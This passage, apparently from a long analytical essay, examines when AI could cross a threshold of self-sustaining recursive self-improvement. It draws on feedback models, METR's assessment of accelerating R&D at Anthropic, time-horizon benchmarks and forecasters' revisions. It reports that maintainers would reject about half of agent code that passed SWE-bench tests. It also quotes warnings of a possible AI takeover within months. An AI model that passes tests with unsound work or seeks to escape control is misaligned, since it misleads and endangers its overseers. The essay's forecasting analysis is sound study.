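Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, is more sceptical. In a guest post on the blog Noahpinion in September 2026, he argued that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger than it is today to sustain itself. If strength means k, his estimate puts k between 0.1 and 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that the loop would need to be only about 1.8 times stronger.

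Naam expects AI to improve itself without human help at some point. He doubts that this would lead to runaway growth, because he assumes that research will keep running into diminishing returns without a major conceptual breakthrough. He also assumes that today's data are a fair guide to the strength of the self-improvement loop, though he allows that better data could change his view. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he may be making the same mistake.

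Part of Naam's evidence is OpenAI's record of how well its models do on the company's own research tasks. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded without help 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. He would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to manage tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long, based on benchmark scores. July's results were similar to the average for the whole period. If the length of the real research tasks that models could complete didn't grow, Tadepalli's return on capability, which assumes rapid growth, is much too high. But researchers may also have given the models harder tasks as they improved, which would hide some of the progress.

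These figures help estimate how soon AI could do research alone, but they are much weaker evidence about whether progress would then accelerate. A model that needs help every quarter of an hour can still make a researcher far more productive, and diminishing returns after full automation depend on r, on which the evidence is mixed. A large shortfall in the strength of the loop also need not take long to close. If that strength doubled every year, a 5- to 10-fold shortfall would disappear in about two to three years.

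### Limits on the speed of the loop

The infinite series that fits into 41 months depends on improvements feeding back immediately, but each round of the real loop takes time. Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that, with this delay, growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the length of each round shrinks quickly towards zero.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers and therefore work twice as fast on the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then half a year, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if rounds of improvement last 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit, so only finitely many are finished by any given date. Capability then stays finite at every date, even if each round brings an enormous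 gain.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short. If each round in the r = 2 example brings one doubling and no round can take less than three months, the first five doublings go ahead as before and each later one takes three months. This limit prevents software efficiency from becoming infinite in a finite time, but it delays a thousandfold gain by only nine months, from 40 months to 49.

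Ord thinks it plausible that growth would speed up as machines take over the self-improvement loop, settle at a fast exponential rate once each round can't get any shorter, and level off as capability nears some ceiling. He adds that even a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

### Would anyone notice the crossing?

Robin Hanson, who doubts that a single project could suddenly pull far ahead, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano have long argued for a more gradual transition than the visible jump in progress that people often picture at the threshold. Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that before anyone builds AI that is superb at improving AI, someone will build AI that is fairly good at it, and this will already be speeding up progress. He still expected the transition to be fast by historical standards, with the world economy doubling over a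 four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

The basic model supports their view of the crossing itself, because the pace of progress barely changes as r passes 1. After a doubling that takes 12 months, the next takes 12.4 months if r is 0.95 and 11.6 months if r is 1.05. Nobody measures software progress precisely enough to detect the difference.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model that includes delays. He defines a reproduction number with a threshold of 1, like k in the reactor analogy. The number rises when better AI adds more to research and when a larger share of that gain survives testing and deployment. It falls as research gets harder.

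Burtsev placed AGI halfway to the limit of the present research paradigm and superintelligence four fifths of the way. He set the baseline without feedback so that AGI arrives in 24 years, in line with expert surveys. He then varied the strength of the feedback. These settings are illustrative, so only the comparison between scenarios matters.

| Feedback | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
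|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 96 |
| Always below critical | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| Slightly above critical for a time | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| Moderate takeoff | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| Strong takeoff | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Feedback that never reaches the critical level still brings AGI forward by about 2.7 years and superintelligence by about 22. In the third scenario, the reproduction number peaks at about 1.06 and drops below 1 again well before AGI. Someone who first checked for self-sustaining acceleration when AI reached the human level would find none, even though AI had crossed the threshold years earlier and progress was far ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

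Delays also make the crossing harder to notice. If the reproduction number is 1.2 and improvements take half a year to feed back, the effect of a small extra improvement in Burtsev's model takes at least 1.9 years to double, however many researchers and chips a developer adds. If companies learn from one another's advances, the industry as a whole can also cross the critical level while every company on its own is still below it.

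Progress could still jump suddenly, since most of the speed-up may arrive only when AI takes over people's last remaining tasks. But this jump would happen whether r was 0.8 or 1.2, so neither a sudden acceleration nor a smooth passage at full automation would prove whether AI had crossed the threshold. Better evidence would be whether each doubling afterwards takes less time than the last on the same chips.

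### Thresholds above the human level, or none

There may be no threshold, since most of the ranges for r extend below 1 and scarce compute for experiments could push the true value lower than past data suggest. There is also some probability that the threshold lies above the human level. The loop might sustain itself only once AI has much better judgement than the best researchers about what to try. A new research paradigm could also make more easy improvements available after the old ones ran out.

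The earlier forecaster put 40% of the probability at the human level, 100, and spread the rest evenly below it. If this forecaster moves that 40%, putting 15% above 100 and 25% on there being no threshold, the chance that the threshold lies in the next ten points stays at 6%. It is 10% for someone who spreads all the probability evenly below 100. These doubts about r therefore lower the chance of a near threshold by less than half, and they would have to be far stronger to make it negligible.

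If AI reached level 100 and the forecaster could be sure that it had not crossed the threshold, the probability that no threshold exists would rise to 62.5%, with the other 37.5% spread over higher levels. This forecast has no median level, because it gives more than half of the probability to there being no threshold. The forecaster can still give the chance that AI crosses the threshold before reaching any given level.

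## What has been measured so far?

In 2013 Muehlhauser knew of no measure of AI progress that both rose regularly and had a particular score that would mark the arrival of human-level AI. Several measures have since risen steadily enough to extrapolate. In November 2026 METR reported that one of them was rising about twice as fast as before at Anthropic, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. But nobody knows which score on any of these measures marks the threshold for recursive self-improvement.

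### How long a task can AI complete?

METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its results on tasks of different lengths, since models fail more often on tasks that take people longer. The horizon is measured in the time a skilled person needs, which is easier to understand than an index score of, say, 150, because most people have a sense of what a colleague gets done in a day.

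METR considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it used in 2026. Few of those tasks are that long, so the estimates for the best models depend on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length. Suppose a model completes 80% of 16-hour tasks, which means odds of 4 to 1. If the odds halve each time task length doubles, the model's horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) is 64 hours. If the odds fall to a quarter each time, it is 32 hours. On 8-hour tasks, these two curves predict success rates of 89% and 94%, and METR would need a great many such tasks to tell them apart.

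*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 20 November 2026) concludes that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Forecasts are therefore becoming less precise just as models approach the tasks that take several days or weeks and make up much of research.

Longer tasks would still need a clear pass or fail. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this requirement selects for tidy problems and leaves out the mess of real work. He compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. At OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those extrapolations implied, and he finds that the gap is widening.

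METR has its own evidence that test results overstate AI's abilities. In one study in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that recent agents had written for SWE-bench and that had passed the benchmark's tests. A time horizon of several hours therefore doesn't mean that a company can give AI several hours of its researchers' work and use whatever it produces.

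This affects the level of the trend more than its direction. If models' horizon on real work were always a tenth of their horizon on benchmarks, both would double at the same rate, and a forecaster could correct for the difference. Naam's claim is more serious because he says the two horizons are growing at different rates. But he uses little data from Anthropic, which he says has released less detail than OpenAI.

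### Many benchmarks in one score

The Epoch Capabilities Index depends less on any one set of tasks. Epoch AI estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and a capability for each model by finding the values that best fit all the scores. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared through other models tested on both benchmarks. The index can also keep tracking progress after the best models reach full marks on the older benchmarks, as long as someone keeps making harder ones.

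The index's scale is a convention, so a rise from 140 to 150 points need not add as much to AI research as a rise from 150 to 160. The index also shares the limits of its benchmarks, nearly all of which test work with answers that someone can check. A model could gain many points by getting better at mathematics and coding without getting better at judging which experiment to run.

When researchers report that progress has doubled, they mean that the score now rises by twice as many points a year. The ability that forecasters care about may be improving at more or less than twice its earlier rate, depending on whether the later points are worth more or less to research than the earlier ones.

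### Counting AI's share of the research

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervised the work that Claude led. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure depends partly on their judgment.

Even an accurate share would be a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. People may also work much faster with AI's help on the 74% that they still lead, which the share doesn't measure. A share of 100% wouldn't guarantee self-sustaining acceleration either.

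Another measure is the amount of code each person produces. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that coding agents have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. A simplified calculation shows how such an inference works. Suppose coding accounts for a third of the value of a researcher's output, and the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1. Eight times as much code then gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times as much research. If research instead needs code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers who use eight times as much code must be doing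 eight times as much research.

Kwa's weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If AI takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in output is fourfold, and the first calculation gives 1.6 instead of 2. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling and conclusion. Doubling a researcher's output also doesn't double a company's rate of progress if a shortage of chips delays experiments.

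### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR then examined Anthropic's own records. Its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, and data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcounts and spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the assessment at length.

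The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its main evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the AECI have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also used other evidence, much of it unpublished.

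METR would not have expected a marked acceleration by default, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of its assessment. METR reasoned that because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute, some other input would probably have to grow remarkably fast to speed up overall progress. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

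METR's best guess is that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, though it warns that this figure is very uncertain (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Its interviewees said that AI helps mainly by assisting researchers rather than by working fully autonomously, although METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

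Staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double the figure staff gave a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't translate directly into faster progress for the company. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

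A twelvefold gain for each person is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. If labour makes up a third of research costs and compute for experiments stays the same, twelve times as much labour raises research output 2.3-fold at an elasticity of substitution of 1, 2.0-fold at 0.8 and 1.4-fold at 0.5. The polls could also be badly wrong without changing the company's gain much, since a true gain of six times for each person would still raise output 1.8-fold at an elasticity of 1. The polls therefore fit METR's estimate but add little support to it.

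METR also looked for anything that might stop progress in the next 12 months, including shortages of data, of compute for training or experiments, and of new algorithmic ideas. It found no significant bottleneck, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and it says it is not confident in the conclusion. The finding covers a year in which Anthropic can keep buying chips, so it doesn't show that scarce compute would not hinder the loop if the stock of chips stayed fixed, as the definition of the threshold requires.

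### Did the pace really double?

The figure of 1.9 depends on how the scores are analysed. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and that the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

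The estimate also rests on a small number of models, several of them unreleased. One of the big jumps came with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the first half of 2026. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may optimise its models more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate their scores, and that Mythos may have used more compute than the trend implied. If it did use more compute, the jump might not be repeated. METR's access to the compute records makes extra compute a less likely explanation for the acceleration as a whole, but outsiders can't inspect those records.

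dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways, with help from Claude. The points fitted a one-off jump with Mythos followed by growth at about 1.6 times the earlier rate roughly as well as they fitted METR's single change of slope. A jump alone would not fit. The choice matters to a forecaster because a jump adds a fixed amount of progress once, whereas a steeper slope keeps adding to it every month.

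A steeper slope need not come from AI's help with research either. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) responded to METR's findings by pointing out that OpenAI's models had changed similarly a year earlier. Their scores on the public Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain the speedup. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training later.

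This is a good objection, and it also helps make sense of the 1.4. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with a period when OpenAI had already sped up but Anthropic had not. That progress looks less exceptional when compared with the industry as a whole. METR itself lists Anthropic's unusually low growth rate in its early years as one reason it might be overestimating the acceleration.

The two explanations predict different trends. If Anthropic was catching up on reasoning training, its scores should keep rising at the new rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If help from AI is the main cause, the rate should rise further as models improve, and other companies that rely on AI as heavily should speed up too. METR mentions evidence that some growth rates have recently increased again, which slightly favours the second explanation. OpenAI's public models show no second acceleration, which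 favours the first. But METR needed unreleased models to see the full effect at Anthropic, and it had no access to unreleased models at OpenAI.

METR also cautions that it might overestimate the acceleration because the index concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, or underestimate it because growth in the index has sometimes lagged behind growth in real-world impact. A forecaster can reasonably be confident that Anthropic sped up by some amount. There is less reason to be confident that AI caused most of the increase, because much of the evidence for that claim is secret.

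### The missing evidence

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR could state its overall conclusions freely and disclose where they depended on missing material. METR acknowledges that the public must therefore rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

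Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was speeding up the research would be commercially damaging and would show others how to do the same, worsening the risks that worry METR. He said that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

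His reason is plausible, but it applies most strongly to the evidence outsiders most need. A list of what makes AI research faster helps competitors for the same reason it helps forecasters. Readers who doubt the 80% figure, including those who think it is too low, cannot redo the calculation to check it.

The redactions shouldn't change a forecast much in either direction, because METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Thezvi reads the assessment as a hint that the full case is stronger than the public one, which may be true.

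KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated how much the company's AI development was accelerating. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which might have given it a motive to exaggerate its pace instead. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.

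### Open-ended research

To reach the upper bound on the threshold, AI must match the best researchers at the whole job, including the parts that aren't scored automatically. Anthropic's index shows little about those parts. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. If that is right, AI was still short of the upper bound in October 2026, though the statement doesn't show how far short.

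This shortfall is compatible with a doubling of Anthropic's pace, because a researcher who chooses the question, rejects the bad results and leaves the engineering to agents can work much faster than before, even if the agents would produce nothing of value alone. If AI caused most of the acceleration, it was already making a large difference while well below the level of the best researchers. That is evidence against the scenario in which AI contributes almost nothing until it reaches that level.

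### Why a speed-up doesn't locate the threshold

A test for self-sustaining acceleration would require holding Anthropic's researchers and chips constant, which METR could not do. METR found that training compute had not grown faster than before, but it was still growing and contributing to Anthropic's progress.

The reactor analogy gives a rough estimate of how strong the loop might be, since a loop with k below 1 eventually multiplies outside progress by 1/(1 − k). If Anthropic is progressing at twice its earlier rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, its rate without AI would be 1.2 times the earlier one. AI therefore multiplies its rate by 2/1.2, or 1.67, which corresponds to a k of 0.4. The same calculation gives a k of 0.18 for an overall speed-up of 1.3 and 0.53 for a speed-up of 3. Cunningham and colleagues' figures implied a k of about 0.56, and Naam's implied 0.1 to 0.2.

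All these values are below 1, but the calculation tends to make k too low. It assumes that AI contributed nothing before October 2025, and that every improvement so far has had its full effect on later research. The second assumption can hide the threshold completely. Suppose outside inputs add one unit of progress in every round, and each round also gains k times the progress of the round before:

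| Round | Progress with k = 0.5 | Progress with k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 6.1 |

If k is 0.5, progress levels off at about twice its original rate, but if k is 1.1, it passes that rate in the second round and keeps accelerating. Someone who had measured only a doubling could not tell whether the loop was about to level off or had crossed the threshold and would keep accelerating.

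Repeated measurements would help to distinguish these cases. Anthropic estimated the acceleration at no less than 1.5 in its document for Claude Opus 5.5 and at 1.7 in its document for Haiku 5.5. METR later estimated it at 1.9. All three figures are estimates of the average change since late 2025, made with different data, so they don't show that the pace was still increasing from month to month. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher than the Haiku figure because METR included newer, unreleased models.

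Even a precise value of k for today's models would describe the loop only at their level of capability. To find the level at which k reaches 1, forecasters would also need to know how k changes as models improve. METR has measured an acceleration at one company over about a year, but neither its assessment nor the other measures show what time horizon, Epoch index score or share of Anthropic's research led by Claude would correspond to a k of 1.

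## How do forecasters put a date on the threshold, and how have they fared?

To date the threshold, forecasters usually choose a proxy measure, extend its trend, and judge which value would be enough. Past scores help them extend the trend but not judge which value is enough, because the threshold's location is unknown. Moravec's forecast, based on the computing power of the human brain, went wrong in that judgement.

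In April 2025 a group of forecasters released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an intelligence explosion begins in 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* describes one of the methods behind it. The group extended METR's trend in time horizons to the point where AI could do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company does, but much faster and more cheaply.

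The group's later model predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to the AI Futures Project, the model uses time horizons to estimate how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) such an AI requires. Someone still has to judge what time horizon is long enough to count as an automated coder.

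### From a level to a date

If a proxy doubles at a steady rate, the wait is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(required value / current value). Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 16 hours and an automated coder needs a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. The horizon must then double about seven times, which takes 28 months if each doubling takes four.

In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, cut the horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one. A threefold cut is about 1.6 doublings, so it brings the date forward by about 6 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or about 11 months if it doubles every seven.

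When a trend is steep, a large uncertainty about the required level leads to only a modest uncertainty about the date. If a forecaster can't say whether the requirement is one month or eight years, that hundredfold range is only 6.6 doublings, which take 27 months at the faster rate and 47 months at the slower one.

This works only if the trend holds. In the table below, the first doubling takes four months, and each later one takes slightly less, the same, or slightly more time than the one before.

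| Length of each doubling | Wait for a one-year horizon | Wait for a 100-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter than the last | 21 months | 30 months |
| Constant | 28 months | 55 months |
| 10% longer than the last | 38 months | 107 months |

The same hundredfold uncertainty spans almost six years if doublings get longer, and less than one year if they get shorter. In the second case, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, so any requirement, however extreme, is forecast to be met within that time. The forecast therefore depends largely on the assumed trend, whatever AI needs to be able to do.

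Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. With so short a record, it is hard to tell whether the doublings keep getting shorter or the pace changed only once.

The forecast also depends on how well the proxy, AI's time horizon on METR's tasks, tracks its horizon on real work. If the two differ by a constant factor, the forecast date shifts only a little. In autumn 2025 Greenblatt guessed that AI's horizon on engineering tasks inside AI companies was half its horizon on METR's tasks, which would delay the date by one doubling, or four months on a four-month trend. A factor of ten would delay it by about 13 months. A widening gap, like the one Naam reports, matters more, because a real-work horizon that doubles every eight months takes twice as long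 to reach any required length as one that doubles every four.

A steep trend in the proxy also does not reduce the probability that no threshold exists. A forecaster who started with that probability at 25% still has to keep it at 25%.

### Two years of revisions

*AI 2027* sets the intelligence explosion earlier than its team's median forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, but the team kept 2027 partly because he still considered it the single most likely year. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and the post suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

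That December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced a new model that put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding, which accounted for a significant part of the change. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* presented the delay as a reprieve.

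In August 2026 the group moved its dates slightly earlier and said it felt "somewhat more confident" because its model and evidence had improved. Kokotajlo, its most bullish forecaster, then gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029. A SAR is roughly an AI so good at research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human team and no AI.

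METR's assessment of Anthropic came out less than three months later. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a SAR in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

They calculated from METR's figures that AI was progressing at 1.7 times the historical rate. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. The speed-up surprised them, and it was the main quantity they had lowered in December.

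They used several methods to forecast the SAR:

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's "research taste" (its judgement about which ideas to try) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation levels of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the research speed-up that each point on the Epoch index brings | July or December 2027 |
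| Use a toy model by Tom Davidson, assuming that software alone can drive an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the existing model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

The dates are close together, but the methods aren't independent. Most of them use figures about Anthropic, so a mistake about the company would move several dates at once. Davidson's model also assumes the most disputed point, that self-improvement can sustain itself on software alone.

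Lifland and colleagues got the earliest date by keeping the old model and its assumptions and selecting the rare runs that matched METR's estimate. That date depends on the model's tail, its least reliable part, which its developers had little reason to check closely. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later.

A surprise this large is also evidence against the model. Suppose a forecaster initially thought there was a 10% chance that the model was badly wrong, and that a 1.7-fold speed-up had a 30% chance of occurring if it was, but only a 4% chance if the model was sound. Seeing the speed-up raises the probability that the model is badly wrong from 10% to 45%. The forecaster should then base almost half of the new forecast on something other than the filtered model. The simpler extrapolations can provide part of that, and they give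 later dates. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of their error but reached no strong conclusions.

Estimates of AI's contribution to research have also swung widely. An earlier grading by the group, cited on the blog Second Thoughts, put this contribution at only 17% of what *AI 2027* had predicted for that point. In November the group estimated that it was five months ahead of the scenario. AI may really have caught up that quickly, but the two estimates used different evidence, and errors in one or both may explain some of the swing.

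The update's full title says that the intelligence explosion will probably happen in 2027. But a SAR is close to the upper bound on the threshold, not the threshold itself.

### What other forecasters expect

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had been more sceptical about 2027. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from about autumn 2025, Greenblatt took this to mean AI that could, among other things, automate AI research almost completely. He gave it a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027, though he thought it more likely than not within ten years.

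Greenblatt's main reason was that progress would have to be much faster than the trend. METR's trend then implied that by the end of 2026, models would complete 16-hour tasks half the time and three-hour tasks 80% of the time. Models reached the three-hour mark in April. According to thezvi, Greenblatt also expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Both expectations now look too low, but his 6% forecast is still unresolved. He proposed counting Anthropic's prediction as false if AI obviously lacks the predicted abilities at the start of July 2027.

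Paul Christiano made some of the most alarming statements of November 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as seeing "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. He sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, says Christiano described a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months in an interview.

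These statements are about harm, which could come before or after the threshold. They also can't be scored, since "a reasonable chance" might mean 5% or 40%, and six months without harm would fit either. Christiano's earlier expectation of a gradual transition doesn't contradict them, because progress can speed up smoothly and still become very fast within a year.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a colleague of METR's assessors, explains how a doubling of progress could lead to such short forecasts. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so if labour and compute matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. Faster progress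 also uses up easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate of the required labour increase to about tenfold.

If each gain in capability speeds researchers up further, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls this extrapolation naive. It assumes that the feedback continues, without showing that the feedback is stronger than the critical value. Cotra hadn't worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version.

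Mowshowitz, who writes the thezvi blog, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat under 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody had anything close to one by the end of 2028. Mother Jones found that even among people who worry about extreme risks from AI, most expect them in a few years, not a few months.

Larger panels give much later dates, partly because they forecast more demanding events. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median of 2050 for AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median is conditional on such AI arriving before 2100, so if the chance of that is 80%, for example, the chance of it arriving by 2050 is 40%. The gap between 2027 and 2050 is about half the 45 years that once separated Yudkowsky's median from Shulman's. But AI could take over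 AI research long before it outperforms top professionals in every other field.

Forecasts in a survey by the research group AI Impacts depend heavily on how the question is worded. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the survey's fourth round, which was conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, respondents gave a median of 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. When the latest round asked instead when AI could automate every occupation, the median was 2098.

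The two questions describe nearly the same event, but the median answers are 56 years apart, and the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. A forecaster who quotes only one of these medians leaves out most of the uncertainty. Only about 10% of the invited researchers responded, and those at the leading companies were probably under-represented.

METR (2025) asked another group, made up of experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions), to suppose that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. The surveyed experts thought a threefold acceleration of AI progress would then be more likely than not, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical. Better measurements of how fast AI is advancing would not settle this disagreement, because it was about what happens near the threshold.

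Naam still rejects the near dates after METR's assessment, although he praises many of the forecasters' past predictions as strikingly accurate. He objects to using benchmark scores as a proxy, so even a perfect extrapolation of them would not resolve his objection.

### Were the intervals too narrow?

Research on expert judgement gives reason to distrust confident forecasts. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting checkable political and economic predictions from experts. He reported in 2005 that the experts had been no more accurate than a chimpanzee throwing darts, as Harford recalls in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*. Tetlock later identified superforecasters, who did much better.

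Superforecasters' skill doesn't seem to have carried over fully to AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July.

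Todd himself predicted faster progress than most forecasters, but AI improved even faster than he expected. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year before that.

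Three of his five formal forecasts are inside his intervals so far. This doesn't prove much by itself, because even if these were well-calibrated 80% intervals with independent errors, he would get three or fewer right about 26% of the time, or 8% with 90% intervals. But in both misses he predicted much slower progress than occurred, which suggests that his forecasts were centred too late as well as being too narrow.

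One of his explanations shows how an interval can become too narrow. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster trend that had begun in 2024 would continue or progress would return to its old pace, so he often predicted something halfway between. Suppose a time horizon doubles either every seven months or every four. Over 20 months, it grows about 7-fold in the first case and 32-fold in the second. A forecast of 15-fold growth, with an interval from 7.5-fold to 30-fold, excludes both. A forecaster who is unsure which trend will hold needs an interval wide enough to contain both results.

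The AI Futures group may also have missed because its distribution was too narrow. On a normal curve, a value with a 4% chance of being exceeded lies about 1.75 standard deviations above the centre. If the group had kept the same centre but doubled the standard deviation, the chance of exceeding that value would have been 19%, and a 1.7-fold speed-up would have been only mildly surprising. One miss isn't enough to tell whether the distribution was too narrow or its centre too low.

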